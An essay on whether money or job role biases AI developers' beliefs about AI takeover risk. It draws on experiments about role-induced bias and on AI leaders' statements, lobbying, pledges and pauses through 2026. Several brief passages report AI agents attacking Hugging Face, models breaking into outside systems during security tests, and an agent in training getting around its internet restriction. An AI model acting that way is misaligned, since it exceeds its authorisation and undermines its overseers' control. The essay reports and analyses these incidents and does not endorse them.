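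Before negotiating, each student guessed what the judge had awarded and earned a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000. As Landeo (2014) points out in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, the students knew that the other side would not see their guesses, so they had nothing to gain by bluffing. Some pairs learned their roles before they read the testimony. Others read it and guessed the award before learning theirs.

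| | Learned roles before reading | Learned roles after guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the motorcyclist's guess and the driver's | $18,555 | $6,936 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 28% | 6% |

Students who guessed before they had a role could not have been biased towards it, so the $6,936 difference between the two random groups must be due to chance, and it was not statistically significant. The settlement rates are more informative. Once these students learned their roles, they had as much money at stake as the others, yet nearly all of them settled. If a financial stake were enough to bias beliefs at any time, their beliefs should have diverged and they should have failed to settle about as often as the others.

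The order matters because people seem to go wrong while taking in the evidence. According to Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, the design rests on the hypothesis that it's easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already made. A student who already knows she is the motorcyclist notices the driver's mistakes and skims over her own. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also conclude that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively.

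It took very little money to produce this effect. A gap of $18,555 in the case was worth less than $2 to either student.

In a follow-up with 49 pairs of business students, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, asked half the participants to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. In that group, the two sides' guesses differed by $4,676 on average, and 4 percent of pairs failed to settle. Among the rest, the figures were $21,783 and 35 percent. In earlier work, merely telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune. When Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind reminds viewers that a lab pays her, she may therefore help them correct for her bias without reducing it.

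An engineer who worked through the arguments about AI takeover before any company offered her a job is roughly like the students who read the file before learning their side, while one who first meets those arguments after two years at a company is more like the students who already had a side. The comparison is imperfect because the students all read the same file, were assigned their sides, and could check their guesses against a real award within the hour. AI staff choose their employers and see evidence that outsiders don't, and nobody can yet look up the right answer.

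### Whether the pay or the side causes the bias

People can become biased with no money at stake. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, anonymously surveyed 391 law students after they had argued a real insider trading case in class. He had randomly assigned them to represent the government, represent the defendant or play a judge. More than half of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of the defendant's lawyers, with the judges in between. Most of the students had received their roles no more than about 40 minutes earlier.

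Spamann reminded some of the students that they were no longer advocates and that he wanted a neutral opinion, but the reminder had no detectable effect. The exercise was over, so they no longer had any reason to want their side to win. He therefore prefers "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning", which implies that people still have a motive.

He also explains how researchers can detect bias when nobody knows the right answer. If two randomly chosen groups make systematically different predictions about the same case, at least one group must be wrong, though the difference doesn't show which one, or whether both are. The same logic would apply to estimates of the probability of an AI takeover if someone could randomly assign researchers to companies and universities.

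Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele studied international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign sides, and found that even experienced debaters came to believe factual claims that favoured their own side. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after debaters had spent an hour hearing the other side's arguments and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

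Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tried to separate the effect of pay from that of having a side. They put 112 people in groups of four to negotiate the sale of a fictional firm, with a buyer, a seller and an agent advising each. Some agents earned a flat $9. Others earned more if the price suited their client, or depended on the client for a bonus at the end. Afterwards, every agent gave the experimenter a private valuation of the firm and earned an extra $3 if it was close to that of a panel of finance and accounting professors.

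The sellers' agents valued the firm at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, a difference of nearly $8 million. The agents' own estimates of how far their roles had moved their valuations accounted for only about $1 million of that difference. The method of payment made no significant difference to the bias, and agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, still gave valuations that favoured their clients.

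This result is weaker than it sounds because a study this small could easily miss a real effect of pay. The 56 agents were divided among six combinations of side and pay, with about nine in each. The sums were also tiny. An agent paid by results gained 50 cents for each million dollars the price moved in the client's favour, which is a poor guide to how shares worth millions might affect someone's judgement.

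Moore and his co-authors also tested 130 auditors, with an average of five years' experience, from one of the four largest accounting firms. The auditors read about five companies with debatable accounts. Those told to imagine that the company had hired them approved the accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those told to imagine working for an outside investor. The gap is modest, but the auditors had strong reasons to be careful. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and their previous employer, Arthur Andersen, had just collapsed in a scandal over its audits. Years of experience did not affect the answers.

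If being on a side biases people more than pay does, critics of the AI companies may be right that developers are biased but partly wrong about why. Paying engineers in cash instead of shares would leave much of the bias in place. People at universities and safety organisations would be biased in the same way, even if they own no shares, because they also have colleagues, a cause and a public position to defend.

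### Chemicals, drug trials and bankers' homes

The stakes are much larger in real industries than in these experiments, but nobody assigns the jobs at random. In 1992, Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic published a survey of members of the US Society of Toxicology. Toxicologists in industry tended to see chemicals as less dangerous than those at universities or in government did, although all had similar training.

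Calm people may prefer to work for chemical companies, but that does less to explain a finding Slovic later described from this line of surveys. Industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than academics that animal tests predict effects on people, but many of them lost that confidence when asked about tests showing that a chemical caused cancer. This looks like motivated reasoning, since they trusted a method until it gave an unwelcome result. A more innocent explanation is that researchers often give animals enormous doses in cancer tests, which some scientists think exaggerates the danger to people.

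The method would work well for AI. A researcher could describe a safety test to staff at companies and universities, tell half of each group that the AI model passed and the other half that it failed, and ask everyone how much they trust the test. If company staff trusted the test less when told the model had failed, and university staff did not, that would be better evidence of bias than any difference in their general outlook. It would not be conclusive, because someone with good reasons to think a model is safe should be more surprised by a failure and might reasonably doubt the test.

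In 2017, Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, published a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues that combined the results of 75 papers on who pays for trials of drugs and medical devices. Trials sponsored by the manufacturer were 27 percent more likely than others to find that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent trials found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The sponsored trials were no worse on the usual checks of quality, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was receiving which treatment.

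A company can get favorable trial results without changing anyone's mind, for example by comparing its drug with a weak dose of a rival's or by leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Every scientist involved may still honestly report what happened. But Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored trials than in other trials, which suggests that some of the slant comes from interpretation. The review gives readers good reason to ask who chose the tests when a company publishes evidence that its AI is safe, but it doesn't show what the company's researchers privately think.

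Critics accused bankers of selling investments before the 2008 crash that were based on mortgages they knew would fail. In "Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" (2014), the economists Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong studied what people in finance had believed by using public property records to trace the personal home purchases of 400 mid-level managers who worked with such investments. A manager who knew that house prices were about to collapse should have sold, rented or at least put off buying a bigger home.

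During the boom, the managers in mortgage finance were more likely than lawyers, or analysts who covered other industries, to buy a second home or move to a more expensive one, and on average their homes did worse as investments. People rarely risk their own savings to keep up a lie, so most of these managers probably believed what their industry was saying. This is strong evidence against deceit, but it doesn't show that money caused the mistake. People who were enthusiastic about property may have gone into mortgage finance, and colleagues may have made one another more optimistic.

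An equivalent of the house is hard to find for AI. An engineer who stops paying into her pension might expect everyone to be dead by 2040, or she might expect AI to make everyone so rich that she won't need one. No investment pays out after human extinction, and nobody can move somewhere safer. Private choices could still show what people believe about smaller dangers. If engineers publicly called their company's agents secure but refused to connect their own bank accounts to them, it would be reasonable to treat the refusal as better evidence of what they believe.

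### The certainty trough

Everyone in these studies who worked for a side or an industry was close to the matter in some way, but closeness to a technology can also make people less sure of it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed this when he studied nuclear missile guidance systems for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). Engineers who built and tested the systems knew how many assumptions lay behind the published accuracy figures, and had some doubts. Officials and officers who relied on the missiles but had not built them were more confident. People outside the programme, such as those who favoured bombers instead, doubted the figures most.

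Uncertainty about a technology is fairly high among the people closest to the work, lower among those at a middle distance, and highest among those furthest away. MacKenzie called the dip in uncertainty the *certainty trough*. The people in it are committed to the technology but see only the finished claims, not the failed tests and arguments that came before them.

The idea has critics. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who spent years among climate scientists, found that people who build climate models can become attached to them and overlook their faults. Some scientists who used the models or compared them with observations were more critical. People close to a technology therefore have a better chance to see its weaknesses, but they may still miss them.

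O'Donovan and colleagues cite MacKenzie in their survey of AI researchers and conclude that "there is more uncertainty among the researchers who are closest to the technology". Their results don't establish this. They asked respondents how much their jobs involved AI, and 75 percent said "mostly", 20 percent "somewhat" and about 5 percent "slightly", but the paper reports no comparison between these groups. The results mainly show that researchers have many different worries. That doesn't mean the researchers are uncertain, since two people can disagree while each is sure of being right.

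A few public examples fit the trough. Jensen Huang and Marc Andreessen, who profit from AI without building the models, dismiss the fear of extinction, while Evan Hubinger, who works on controlling Anthropic's models, takes it seriously. But three other people could show a different pattern. LeCun, for example, has built AI systems for decades, yet he is confident in his views.

MacKenzie's engineers had doubts about only one question, whether the missile would hit its target, but people close to AI work can have doubts about at least two. They may doubt that AI will ever become as powerful as the companies expect, which would make them less afraid, or that people will be able to control it if it does, which would make them more afraid. The certainty trough therefore gives no reason to expect insiders to be more afraid than their investors. It implies only that insiders will be less sure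 of their answers, and surveys that record a single probability don't measure that.

### One gap with four explanations

Company researchers are a little more hopeful about AI than university researchers and trust the companies much more. Such a gap doesn't measure the effect of money on people, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 60 percent of researchers at a company are calm about AI risk, compared with 40 percent at universities, and that the company originally hired 100 people. At least four different histories could have produced this result.

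| Explanation | Calm when hired (%) | Calm now (%) | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | 40 | 60 | 20 worried people persuaded themselves that the risk was small |
| Inside knowledge | 40 | 60 | 20 worried people saw precautions that really work |
| Selection at hiring | 60 | 60 | Nobody changed their mind or left |
| Selection by leaving | 40 | 60 | 33 worried people quit, and nobody changed their mind |

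An ordinary survey can't be used to distinguish between the rows, because it records only the "calm now" column, which is the same in all of them. Research on lawyers has a similar problem. Spamann notes that practising lawyers' predictions favour their own clients, but that lawyers choose which side to work for, so we can't tell how much of the bias comes from the job. He and others therefore studied students, whom they could assign to sides at random.

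Asking people about risk when they join and again later would distinguish selection from a change of mind, but it would not separate motivated reasoning from inside knowledge, because 20 people change their minds in both cases. Interviewing those 20 would not help much, since all of them would say they had looked at the evidence, and Moore's agents show how badly people estimate their own bias.

A small gap doesn't show that money has little effect, either. Suppose a company with a reputation for caution attracts unusually worried people, so that only 20 percent are calm when they arrive. If their shares and colleagues then calm another 20 percent, the company will have the same proportion of calm staff as a university, and no comparison between employers could detect the strong bias.

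### People who left or spoke at a cost

It is easier to tell what people believe when they give up money to warn about AI. Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned after four months. He kept his equity in OpenAI, so his warning was also a *statement against interest*, meaning a claim that harms the speaker's interests if people believe it. The attention it drew brings rewards, perhaps including a new career, but he could not have counted on that. He very probably believes what he said.

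His departure is much weaker evidence that money biases the colleagues he left behind. Selection by leaving would also lead worried people to quit, and those who stayed may have been calm from the start. We also don't know what he would have concluded if he had stayed for four years. Four months may be long enough for a job to affect someone's judgement, since the judgement of Spamann's students was affected in less than an hour.

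Daniel Kokotajlo expected to give up more when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed this would cost him equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep it. He said he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. He had worked on forecasting AI and its dangers before he joined, so he arrived with informed concerns, and his large stake did not allay them. This roughly fits what the lawsuit experiment suggests about people who read the file before taking a side, though one man's case can't confirm it.

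Other departures involved less sacrifice or are harder to interpret. Geoffrey Hinton was 75 and had a long and celebrated career behind him when he left Google. Jan Leike resigned as a head of safety research at OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic within weeks. He gave up a senior post but still thought it worthwhile to work at a company building the same kind of technology, so his resignation is better evidence of what he thought of OpenAI than of what he thought of the risk.

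The public also hears about only some of the people who change their minds. An engineer who decides that the danger is exaggerated has little reason to announce it, and few journalists would report it if she did. Someone who leaves quietly for a job at a bank may have been worried, bored or tired. If ten people resign in alarm from companies that employ thousands, readers could hear about all ten without learning whether five or five hundred others became less worried.

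One advantage of staff letters is that at least some signers still have jobs to lose. That was true of *A Right to Warn* in 2024, and the staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July 2026. However, signing is usually a smaller sacrifice than resigning, and smaller still when many colleagues also sign. The sacrifice also depends on what the employer thinks. By September, Altman, Amodei and Musk had all endorsed the idea in the letter's title, so employees of their companies who supported it after that were agreeing with their employer.

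The number of people who sign a letter is also only a lower limit on how many agree with it. If 300 of 5,000 employees signed one, at least 6 percent would presumably support it, but the other 94 percent would include people who disagreed, never saw it or were afraid to sign. To study the effect of money, a researcher would need to know whether employees with many unvested shares were less likely to sign than colleagues in similar jobs who had few. Even then, she would be measuring what people were willing to say, which may differ from what they believed.

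These cases rule out the strongest form of the accusation against developers, that anyone with enough shares will come to believe AI is safe. They are consistent with a weaker form, that money makes most people somewhat less worried about AI but a few are not swayed.

### How to tell the explanations apart

In a better study, an independent university team would survey people when they applied to AI companies and follow them for several years, including applicants who were rejected, turned down an offer or took university jobs instead. The researchers would ask everyone the same question each time, such as how likely they think an AI takeover is within twenty years. The companies would see only totals, so that an engineer with unvested shares could answer honestly.

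Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the private answers.

| Explanation | At hiring | While shares accumulate | After leaving and selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | New staff are already calmer than other applicants | Individuals stay about the same | Leavers were already more worried than those who stay |
| Motivated reasoning | No difference | Staff grow calmer, especially those with the most shares | Worry may return |
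| Inside knowledge | No difference | Staff change their minds, however many shares they have | Leavers keep their new opinion |

The last column is the least reliable, because a bias people acquire in a job can persist after they leave it. If former employees stayed calm after selling their shares, they might have good reasons, or they might have got used to a comfortable belief.

Vesting dates can help show whether money changes what employees believe or only what they say and do. An employee knows almost the same about AI the day before her shares vest as the day after, and she has wanted the company to do well all along, so her private opinion should hardly change. But after vesting, she can leave without losing those shares. If people criticise their employer or resign much more often just after vesting, while their private answers stay the same, the prospect of losing the shares was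 keeping them quiet without changing their beliefs.

To test whether money changes beliefs about risk, the team would need people who had different amounts at stake for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Companies create such differences by accident. Suppose an engineer receives $500,000 in shares in January, the share price doubles, and a colleague receives $500,000 in shares in July for the same job. The January recruit now holds twice as many shares as the July recruit. If motivated reasoning matters and depends on the size of the stake, January recruits should become calmer about the risk than July recruits once both groups have spent a year at the company.

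A company could also run an experiment by randomly giving half of its new staff company shares and the other half an investment of equal value in a broad fund. With about 400 people in each group, it would have a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference in the proportion who put the risk at 10 percent or more. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,600 people in each group.

Before Israel's 2015 election, the economists Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters shares to trade, to see whether investments would change their opinions. These voters became more likely to support parties that favoured the peace process. The researchers thought this was mainly because following the market taught the voters about the economic costs of conflict, and less because they hoped to profit. Owning shares could similarly lead AI staff to follow the industry more closely, so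 if it changed their beliefs about risk, the change would not necessarily be a bias.

The team could test this by asking company staff and outsiders for predictions that can soon be checked, such as how many security incidents the company will report in the next year or whether its next model will pass a particular safety test. If staff are calmer because they know more, they should predict better than the outsiders, whereas wishful thinking should make them err repeatedly on the hopeful side. Accuracy about the next year would not prove that anyone was right about a takeover, but repeated overconfidence about small failures would be a good reason to distrust their confidence about a large one.

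None of this would separate the effect of owning shares from the effect of belonging to the company, since both halves of the staff would work there. To do that, a company could start with its next group of recruits and randomly assign some new engineers to spend their first three months on either a product team or a team that looks for dangerous behaviour in its models, then compare their answers at the end. It is too late to ask current employees what they thought before they joined, except for the few who wrote it down.

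## Whether AI companies' statements on risk follow their interests

Nobody has run such experiments on the staff of AI companies, but the companies' leaders have publicly discussed AI's dangers for more than ten years, and we can compare what they said with what they stood to gain. If profit makes developers hopeful, we would expect leaders to have played the danger down, and more so as the money grew. If warnings are good for business, we would expect them to have played it up, especially when they needed investors or faced a law they hoped to shape.

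Companies give up little by warning about risk in a speech, so it also matters what they did when acting on a warning meant delaying a product, losing a customer or accepting a law.

### Who warns, and what they sell

The table gives an early public position for each of eight well-known leaders. The first four have since warned of catastrophe, and the other four have mostly played down the risk.

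| Leader | What the company mainly sells | Early position | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (SpaceX, xAI) | Rockets, satellite internet, AI models | 2014: AI is probably "our biggest existential threat" | Head of Tesla and SpaceX, with small investments in AI start-ups |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | AI models | February 2015: superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Head of a start-up investor, ten months before OpenAI's launch |
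| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | AI models | 2016: co-wrote a paper on preventing accidents with AI | Researcher at Google |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Advertising, cloud computing, AI models | 2014: wanted an ethics board as a condition of selling DeepMind to Google | Co-founder and part-owner of DeepMind |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | Advertising | 2016: fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid | Head of Facebook, which had a large AI laboratory |
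| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | Chips for AI | 2023: AI is "no different than how microwaves work" | Head of Nvidia during the AI boom |
| Jeff Bezos (Amazon) | Shopping, cloud computing | 2018: an AI overlord is "not something to worry about" | Head of Amazon |
| Yann LeCun (Meta until 2025) | Advertising | 2019: intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate | Facebook's chief AI scientist |

The people who warn about AI mostly run companies that sell the most advanced models, which seems to support the theory that warnings are advertising. But Huang sells the chips those companies run on, and Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out. If frightening investors were profitable, he had as much reason to do it as anyone. Bezos had a reason too, because Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic. Critics could reply that both men profit from other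 people's warnings and don't need to give any themselves. That may be true, but then the theory fits leaders whether or not they warn.

Colleagues at the same company can also disagree. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. A few days later, the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast.

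The dates in the table count against both theories, because most of these people took their positions before AI had made them much money. Musk and Altman warned about AI before OpenAI existed. Amodei's paper is a weaker example, since he and his co-authors wrote about ordinary accidents and said there was no need to bring in extreme scenarios. A simple explanation for the early warnings is that people who expect AI to become very powerful have more reason both to fear it and to build it than people who expect it to remain a useful tool.

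But someone without a large stake can still have an interest. In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop AI from being developed, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. The email, which became public in a lawsuit between them, matches what Altman was saying publicly at the time. But Musk was rich and already frightened of AI, and he became one of OpenAI's main early donors. Altman could have been sincere and also known that this argument would appeal to Musk.

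The journalist Cade Metz similarly writes in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by pushing into AI. This is about the most direct evidence available of a leader linking talk of danger to his company's interests, and he thought the talk was bad for business. He may also have found the fear silly, as he said two years later.

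LeCun's position is harder to explain by self-interest. He argued for years that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, would not lead to human-level intelligence, even though his employer, Meta, was spending billions on them. Since leaving Meta, he has run a start-up that is developing an alternative, so the same opinion now helps him raise money. But he also held it when it was inconvenient, which suggests that he believes it.

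### What changed as the stakes grew

Altman's statements became more optimistic as OpenAI grew. In June 2015 he said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, he said he did not think humanity would go extinct and expected "the best world ever". His essay *The Intelligence Age* (2024) does not mention extinction, and the only drawback it specifies is disruption to jobs.

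Sam Altman also changed his advice to lawmakers. In May 2023 he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. We would expect roughly this change if a growing stake makes people play down a danger. But he might also have changed his mind because ChatGPT had been on sale for years without a catastrophe, and we can't tell from the record which explanation is right.

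But the trend did not last. By September 2026 OpenAI was far larger than in 2024, and Altman was publicly agreeing that the industry needed to slow down. Amodei also shifted. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on how good the future could be, partly because he had a reputation as a pessimist. He then published an essay on the dangers in January 2026 and called for a slowdown in September. Money alone would not have produced that reversal. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and much of the public was alarmed, so the leaders had better evidence of danger and would also have looked foolish denying it.

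Musk's warning about AI suited his business interests. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He had incorporated xAI about two weeks earlier and had no such system, so a pause would have held back his rivals while he caught up. But he had been giving the same warning for nearly nine years, so he didn't invent it to help xAI.

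### What Anthropic told investors

Companies have to be more careful in what they tell investors than in podcast interviews, because shareholders can sue over a risk that a company knew about and hid. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed for a share sale on Nasdaq. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that some of this concern came from inside the company.

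*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) reports that the list of risks takes up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the list at 69,800 words, over four times the length of Meta's. But a long list doesn't necessarily mean that a company's technology is deadly, since Quantinuum's list is 50,400 words long and few people expect its quantum computers to kill anyone.

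The length of these risk lists is poor evidence, partly because lawyers have good reason to include everything. CNA's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* explains that US law requires the lists and that they protect a company from later lawsuits. The same report shows that a filing can differ greatly from a speech. In January 2026 Musk called building AI data centres in space "a no-brainer", while SpaceX warned investors that the idea depended on unproven technology and might never be commercially viable.

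Anthropic's prospectus, by contrast, seems milder about risk than Amodei's own statements. He has estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance of disaster, and in September he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the whole internet. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator thezvi complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats the difficulty of controlling AI as fairly routine, and plays the danger down "quite a lot". The prospectus looks extreme in Nolan and Mills's comparison because they were comparing it with other companies' filings.

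Anthropic's disclosure to investors uses restrained language about extinction, which would be odd if the company warned of it mainly to impress them. This is weak evidence about its motives, because its lawyers may simply have removed anything vivid. The inclusion of the warnings is also weak evidence, since Anthropic's leaders had made them publicly for years and the company could hardly have left them out.

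A warning of extinction may also do little to deter investors. thezvi points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone. Suppose a share will be worth $112 and a bond $105 if people survive, and both will be worth nothing otherwise. A 10 percent chance of extinction lowers their expected values to $100.80 and $94.50, so the share is still worth about 7 percent more than the bond. The danger might persuade someone to spend her savings now, but it gives her no reason to prefer a different investment.

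Anthropic was quite frank about smaller disasters, which could cost shareholders a great deal. Mills reports that it disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests, though it found no evidence that they had pursued goals of their own. It warned that insurers might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic accident. It also admitted that its success depends on having the best models, and that these might improve faster than its safety measures. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu of the University of Pennsylvania, who sees this as a governance problem rather than an ordinary technology risk, because the company is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that safety could fall behind.

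OpenAI also filed for a share sale in June 2026, but confidentially, as Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* notes, so outsiders can't yet make the same comparison. An older OpenAI notice to investors fits the advertising theory better than anything quoted from Anthropic's prospectus, because it was an enormous boast as well as a warning that they could lose their investment. OpenAI told them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play after human-level AI arrived.

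### When California proposed a law

The signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction gave up very little by signing it. The statement was one sentence long, named no company and called for no specific action. The executives who signed may have gained a reputation for candour and easier access to governments, and those who didn't sign lost nothing obvious. Both sincere and cynical people would therefore have been happy to sign.

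California's SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener in 2024, was a better test because it would have imposed duties on the people who had signed. Developers of the most expensive models would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down, and they would have faced legal action if a model caused a catastrophe. The bill applied to any company doing business in California, so obeying it could not have put OpenAI at a disadvantage to Google.

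OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill meant to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from advanced AI. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such risks and that a state law could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Anthropic first asked for changes, including the removal of a provision that would have let the state punish a company for poor precautions before any harm had occurred. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted many of them, and Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk said that supporting it was a tough call but that California should probably pass it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

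The veto spared all the large developers the bill's cost and legal exposure. OpenAI's opposition to the bill is hard to reconcile with the claim that it talked about extinction in order to get regulated, because the bill was meant to regulate catastrophic risk. OpenAI did say it wanted federal rules, so a believer in regulatory capture could answer that it was seeking a federal licence instead of a state law, but Congress was nowhere near passing any such rules. The episode therefore fits the view that profit leads companies to resist the idea that AI is dangerous, or at least the legal consequences of that idea.

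Anthropic weakened the bill and then gave it lukewarm support. This doesn't fit either theory well, but it is what one would expect from a company that takes the danger seriously and also wants to avoid fines. Musk had the least obvious motive to support the bill. It would have covered his company xAI, although it would also have burdened OpenAI, which he was suing.

### A dropped pledge and several pauses

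In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic lost some trust among people who had admired the pledge, but the change left it free to keep up with OpenAI.

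Critics who think money biases judgement can reasonably cite this as evidence, because the promise lasted only until keeping it might have cost the company money. But a sincere pessimist could also have dropped the promise if he thought, like the chief executive in the earlier race between two companies, that stopping alone would barely reduce the risk. The episode shows that Anthropic will not accept a large competitive loss for a pause it thinks would achieve little, but it is weaker evidence of how dangerous the company believes AI to be.

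In the same month, Anthropic gave up business for a different principle. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to let them use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its rivals were free to take the work. The Department of War also labelled the company a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic has told investors the dispute could badly damage its reputation and lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. The dispute shows that the company will sometimes lose money over a stated belief, but it isn't evidence about takeover, because it was mostly about what people might do with AI.

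The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026 followed accidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had stopped outside cyber tests and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

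Both companies lost weeks of work to these pauses, in a race where they think weeks matter. A company would have had little reason to pause if it welcomed frightening publicity or had convinced itself there was no danger. But the pauses don't show that either company was worried about extinction. Their models had broken into real organisations, and the risk of lawsuits, investigations and angry customers could have been reason enough to stop.

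The same goes for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model because it didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, and thezvi thought a month later that it was clearly the best model available. OpenAI therefore fell behind its closest rival, at least for a time. thezvi was already expecting a version 6.2, so OpenAI may turn out to have delayed a product rather than abandoned it.

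A hypothetical example shows how a purely selfish company might decide whether to release a risky model. Suppose the release would earn $3 billion but carry a 5 percent chance of an accident that would cost the company $100 billion in damages and lost customers. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the company would hold the model back. Now suppose the accident would do $1 trillion of harm, but the company would pay only $50 billion because it could go bankrupt and leave its victims to bear the rest. Its expected loss falls to $2.5 billion, so it would release the model, even though the expected harm to everyone is $50 billion. Self-interest can therefore explain caution about accidents that a company would survive and have to pay for, but it is a much weaker explanation for caution about an AI takeover.

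### Slowing down together

On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed itself only to letting in the evaluators. Altman promised to match that commitment and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI.

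Six weeks later, Anthropic's position had not changed. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company will accept the evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He adds that its core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

Anthropic's contracts also make pausing expensive. It owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of that, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. That is about $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. It could keep selling its existing models during a pause, but customers might leave for a rival that had not paused, and it would still have to pay for the cloud computing.

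Companies in this position, like the two in the earlier race, might sincerely want a rule that bound them all. Their leaders would warn about the danger, keep building and ask the government to step in, and they wouldn't necessarily be hypocrites. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would say the same things. A slowdown preserves the companies' ranking, so it would suit Anthropic better in October, when thezvi thought it had the best model, than during the summer, when he says it was struggling against OpenAI.

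One way to distinguish concern about risk from self-interest is to see which detailed rules a company accepts. A worried company should support a rule that binds it and its rivals equally, even if the rule is costly, while a company seeking an advantage would want one that costs other firms more. OpenAI did badly by this standard in 2024, when it opposed SB 1047, which would have bound every large developer active in California. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, but there is no such law yet against which to test its position.

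On 29 September, Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The agreement is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press described it as an accord to "self-police". An auditor costs very little by these companies' standards, and a company that breaks the agreement risks only embarrassment.

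Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders play down the danger, signed the same accord as Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders warn of it, so one cannot tell from the signatures who is worried. The companies can now cite the accord when lawmakers propose a binding law, and Trump could claim to have acted without imposing rules on an industry he had vowed never to stifle. This supports Kayser-Bril's suspicion that frightening talk tends to end in voluntary promises, though the accord also suited companies that had never talked that way.

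### Money in the 2026 elections

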